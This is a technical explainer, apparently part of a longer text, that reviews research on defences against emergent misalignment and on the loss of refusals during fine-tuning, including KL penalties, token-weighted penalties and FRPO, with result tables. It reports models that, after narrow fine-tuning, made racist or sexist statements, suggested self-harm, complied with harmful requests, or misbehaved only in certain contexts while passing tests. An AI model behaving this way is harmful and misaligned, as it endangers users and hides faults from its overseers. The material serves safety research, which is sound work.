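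Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then made racist and sexist statements and suggested self-harm in reply to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct. A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned one can misbehave on a much wider range of prompts.

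### A KL penalty on the new examples

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service control the training method but not the data. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) looked for defences such a company could apply to every training run. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly bad answers in coding, law, medicine and security. Another language model then judged the trained models' answers to general questions.

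They compared five defences:

- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, computed on the new examples themselves.
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
- Persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting, which applies the same idea in words by telling the model during training that it is malicious.
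- Interleaving, which mixes good answers to general requests into the data. An improved version selects answers that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned in the trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
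| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

*Percentage of answers from the seven-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four fields from the results of Kaczér and colleagues.*

The KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 90 to 92 percent in every field and left the fewest incoherent answers. It also nearly halved the bad behaviour in the trained field. Kaczér and colleagues count that as a drawback, because they want a defence that lets the model learn the trained behaviour but keeps it from spreading beyond that field. The larger model showed the same pattern. After legal training, for example, the penalty lowered its misalignment from 40.8 to 5.8 percent on general questions and from 31.3 to 7.7 percent on legal questions.

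A weaker penalty sometimes avoided this cost.

| Penalty weight | Code: general | Code: in field | Medicine: general | Medicine: in field | Law: general | Law: in field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

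*Misaligned answers in percent, from single runs by Kaczér and colleagues.*

In the two-weight example, a penalty on the new input reduced learning and forgetting by the same factor. Here, a penalty weight of 0.03 removed 87 percent of the emergent misalignment from code training and about half of it from medical training, with almost no effect in the trained field. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment, so a modest improvement can move many borderline answers above that threshold. With legal data, no penalty weight removed most of the general misalignment without also removing most of what the model had learned.

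### Harmless tasks that the penalty blocked

The same penalty can block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning. At one level, plus and times are swapped, so 4 + 2 equals 8. After plain fine-tuning, the model answered 30 to 38 percent of questions correctly at the three levels with altered symbols. With the KL penalty, it scored 0, 1 and 0 percent, the same as before training. None of the other defences they tried on this task prevented learning.

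This failure is more severe than we would expect from the penalty weight alone. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the loss is lowest when that probability rises to about 91 percent under forward KL, or 68 percent under reverse KL. Errors can accumulate over an answer with several steps, but that would not normally reduce the score to zero, so something about the training run probably contributed.

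The penalty did not stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, which the original model never did correctly. Plain fine-tuning reached 41.6 percent and the penalised version 44.6 percent. The model copies its answers from a given passage in this task, so the training may have conflicted less with what it had already learned. In RL on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty. It reached 87.7 percent with a penalty weight of 0.1, but only 61.3 percent, below the original model, with a weight of 1.

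### How far to trust the measured rates

Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the prompts in the standard benchmark substantially changes the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples undid the damage almost at once, then traced most of this effect to differences in answer length between the datasets. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of their scoring with a stronger judge, the scores changed but the ranking of the defences stayed the same, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

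A model with a low misalignment rate can also still be misaligned in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three remedies: diluting bad data with good data, training on good answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting. After each one, a model could pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data. This weakens the case for interleaving over the KL penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty is better, because the penalty wasn't among the remedies studied.

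### Why training prefers the general solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that training tends not to find this narrow solution because a general one requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the spread to other behaviour, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

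The two-weight example has the same structure. The squared changes in the weights add up to 2 for the general solution, (1, 1), and 4 for the narrow one, (0, 2). Training reached the narrow solution only with a penalty on the old input. If training then continues without that penalty, the weights stay at (0, 2) because the loss there is zero. But even a slight pull towards small changes, such as the weight decay that many training recipes include, would gradually move them back to (1, 1).

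Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. Among runs that learned the narrow task well, none stayed better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the view that the general solution is easier to reach, although other methods might still find a narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested.

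If the preference is real, a penalty applied during one training run gives only temporary protection. A company that runs every fine-tuning job itself can keep applying the penalty, but it cannot make other people do so once they can download the weights.

### Concentrating the penalty on refusals

A penalty on every token restricts a lot of learning that has nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues proposed restricting mainly the first few tokens, because refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

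Their method multiplies the usual training gradient for each token by

2 / ( 1 + (p/p0)^β )

where p and p0 are the probabilities that the adapted and original models give to that token in the training example. At the start, p equals p0 and the factor is 1, so training proceeds normally. As the token becomes more likely than it was originally, the factor shrinks. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 20 times as likely as before, the factor is 0.37 at the first position, 0.005 at the next four and 0.85 after that. The method can be derived from RL with a separate KL penalty for each position.

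After training on conversation summaries with the method, Llama gave harmful answers 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent after ordinary training. Its summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. When the training data were harmful, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6 percent instead of 88.9. The method reduced performance more in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5 percent to 37.4, compared with 41.7 under ordinary training, but Gemma's accuracy did not suffer.

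Later results were less favourable. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on newer models, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the method scored 56.0 percent on school mathematics, no better than before training, compared with 81.7 percent after ordinary SFT. It also still gave harmful answers to 80 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

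Wang and colleagues choose tokens by their content instead of their position. They compare a chat model with its pretrained predecessor on harmful requests and pick the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most, such as "cannot" and "but". They then penalise forward KL over only those tokens, giving more weight to the ones that changed most.

Wang and colleagues also change the original model's predictions. On a harmful training example, a KL penalty compares the two models partway through a harmful answer. Given that text, the original model is itself less likely to refuse, so staying close to it provides little protection. Wang and colleagues therefore blend in a second set of predictions, which the original model makes from the answer so far, without the user's request.

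| Training method | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| KL over all tokens | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| KL over safety tokens only | 88.5 | 69.0 |
| With weights for importance | 89.2 | 51.5 |
| With predictions made without the request | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| With that blend fading later in the answer | 89.1 | 13.5 |

*Results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on classifying news, from Wang and colleagues. Each KL row adds one change to the row above, and harmful answers are on HarmBench.*

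Correcting the original model's predictions lowered the harmful rate by 41 points, while choosing tokens, the step the paper emphasises, lowered it by only 4 on its own. On mathematics, the full method reached 80.9 percent accuracy, keeping nearly all of the task gain, but left the harmful rate at 29.5 percent.

Both methods are designed to preserve refusals. An emergently misaligned model can give bad answers to innocent questions, which it shouldn't refuse anyway, so there is little reason to expect a penalty on refusal tokens to prevent those answers.

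### What the penalty preserves besides safety

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how training four chat models on mathematics and programming changed 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, bias and willingness to accept correction. SFT shifted the scores by 5.0 points on average, with the largest changes in safety and controllability, while RL with checkable answers shifted them by 1.5 points. SFT improved almost as many scores as it worsened (28 and 30 out of 60).

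Adding a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models reduced the average shift from 4.7 points to 3.8 with a weight of 0.1, and to 2.3 with a weight of 0.5. The penalty pulled scores back towards their original values whether training had made them better or worse. If the original model complies with one harmful request in ten, the penalty pulls the fine-tuned model towards that rate, even when the new data would have taught it to refuse more often. Kaczér and colleagues explicitly assume that the original model is aligned.

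That assumption is reasonable when a company protects a finished chat model, but it fails during safety training itself, because the developer wants to change the starting model's behaviour.

### Safety training that survives the next stage

Most defences act during the later fine-tuning, so they help only if whoever does that training uses them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the safety training so that its effects survive ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. Three models are involved: the reference model before safety training, the safety-trained model p, and any later model q that someone might make from p. Their method, FRPO, aims for a high reward even under the worst q within a limited KL divergence of p. In place of the average reward, it maximises

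−λ × ln( Σ p(y) × exp(−r(y)/λ) )

and subtracts the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The expression equals the lowest value, over all possible q, of the average reward under q plus λ × KL(q || p). A smaller λ makes it cheaper for q to move, so training has to guard against larger changes.

Suppose two safety-trained models both have an average reward of 0.9. One earns 0.9 for every answer, while the other earns 1 for 90 percent of its answers and 0 for the rest. With λ = 0.2, the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. Later training can raise the second model's share of zero-reward answers from 10 to 50 percent at a reverse KL of just 0.51 nats, whereas the first model has no such answers to amplify.

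The theory also implies that λ should be roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the KL divergence that later training is likely to cause. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a range of ordinary fine-tuning runs, most of which moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. The reward's standard deviation in safety training was about 0.07, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35. The best value in their tests was 0.2.

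They trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with FRPO and with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or mathematics. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models and learned the new tasks about as well. A parallel experiment on mathematical ability gave the clearest numbers. After training on mathematics, both models solved 73.0 percent of a set of competition problems. After further training on programming, the GRPO model solved 42.3 percent and the FRPO model with λ = 2 solved 64.5 percent. Their programming scores were almost identical, at 62.5 and 62.4 percent.

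In the safety experiments, both methods ended at about the same KL divergence from the reference, so distance does not explain FRPO's advantage. In a separate test, among FRPO runs that kept the model helpful and its answers diverse, those with a weaker KL penalty moved further from the reference and kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues explain that a strong penalty leaves training too little room to find a solution whose reward holds up when the model changes.

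The earlier formula for KL-penalised RL suggests a simpler reason why keeping a model close to the reference during safety training can make that training less durable under later fine-tuning. Suppose the reference model answers a harmful request half the time, safety training gives a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, and later fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 100.

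| Penalty weight in safety training | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |

*Percentages for the worked example, at the optimum of safety training.*

The stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's willingness to answer, so later training has more to amplify. This reasoning may not fully apply to ordinary safety training, because real fine-tuning might not multiply the odds of answering by the same factor in both cases, and the experiment varied the penalty only within FRPO. Developers also can't simply drop the penalty, because a model that moves too far from the reference can start to exploit flaws in the reward.

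Protection during later fine-tuning can still help after durable safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues added a small amount of replay to the later mathematics data, using the safety-trained model's own answers to 5 percent of the safety prompts, and the FRPO model kept even more of its safety reward.
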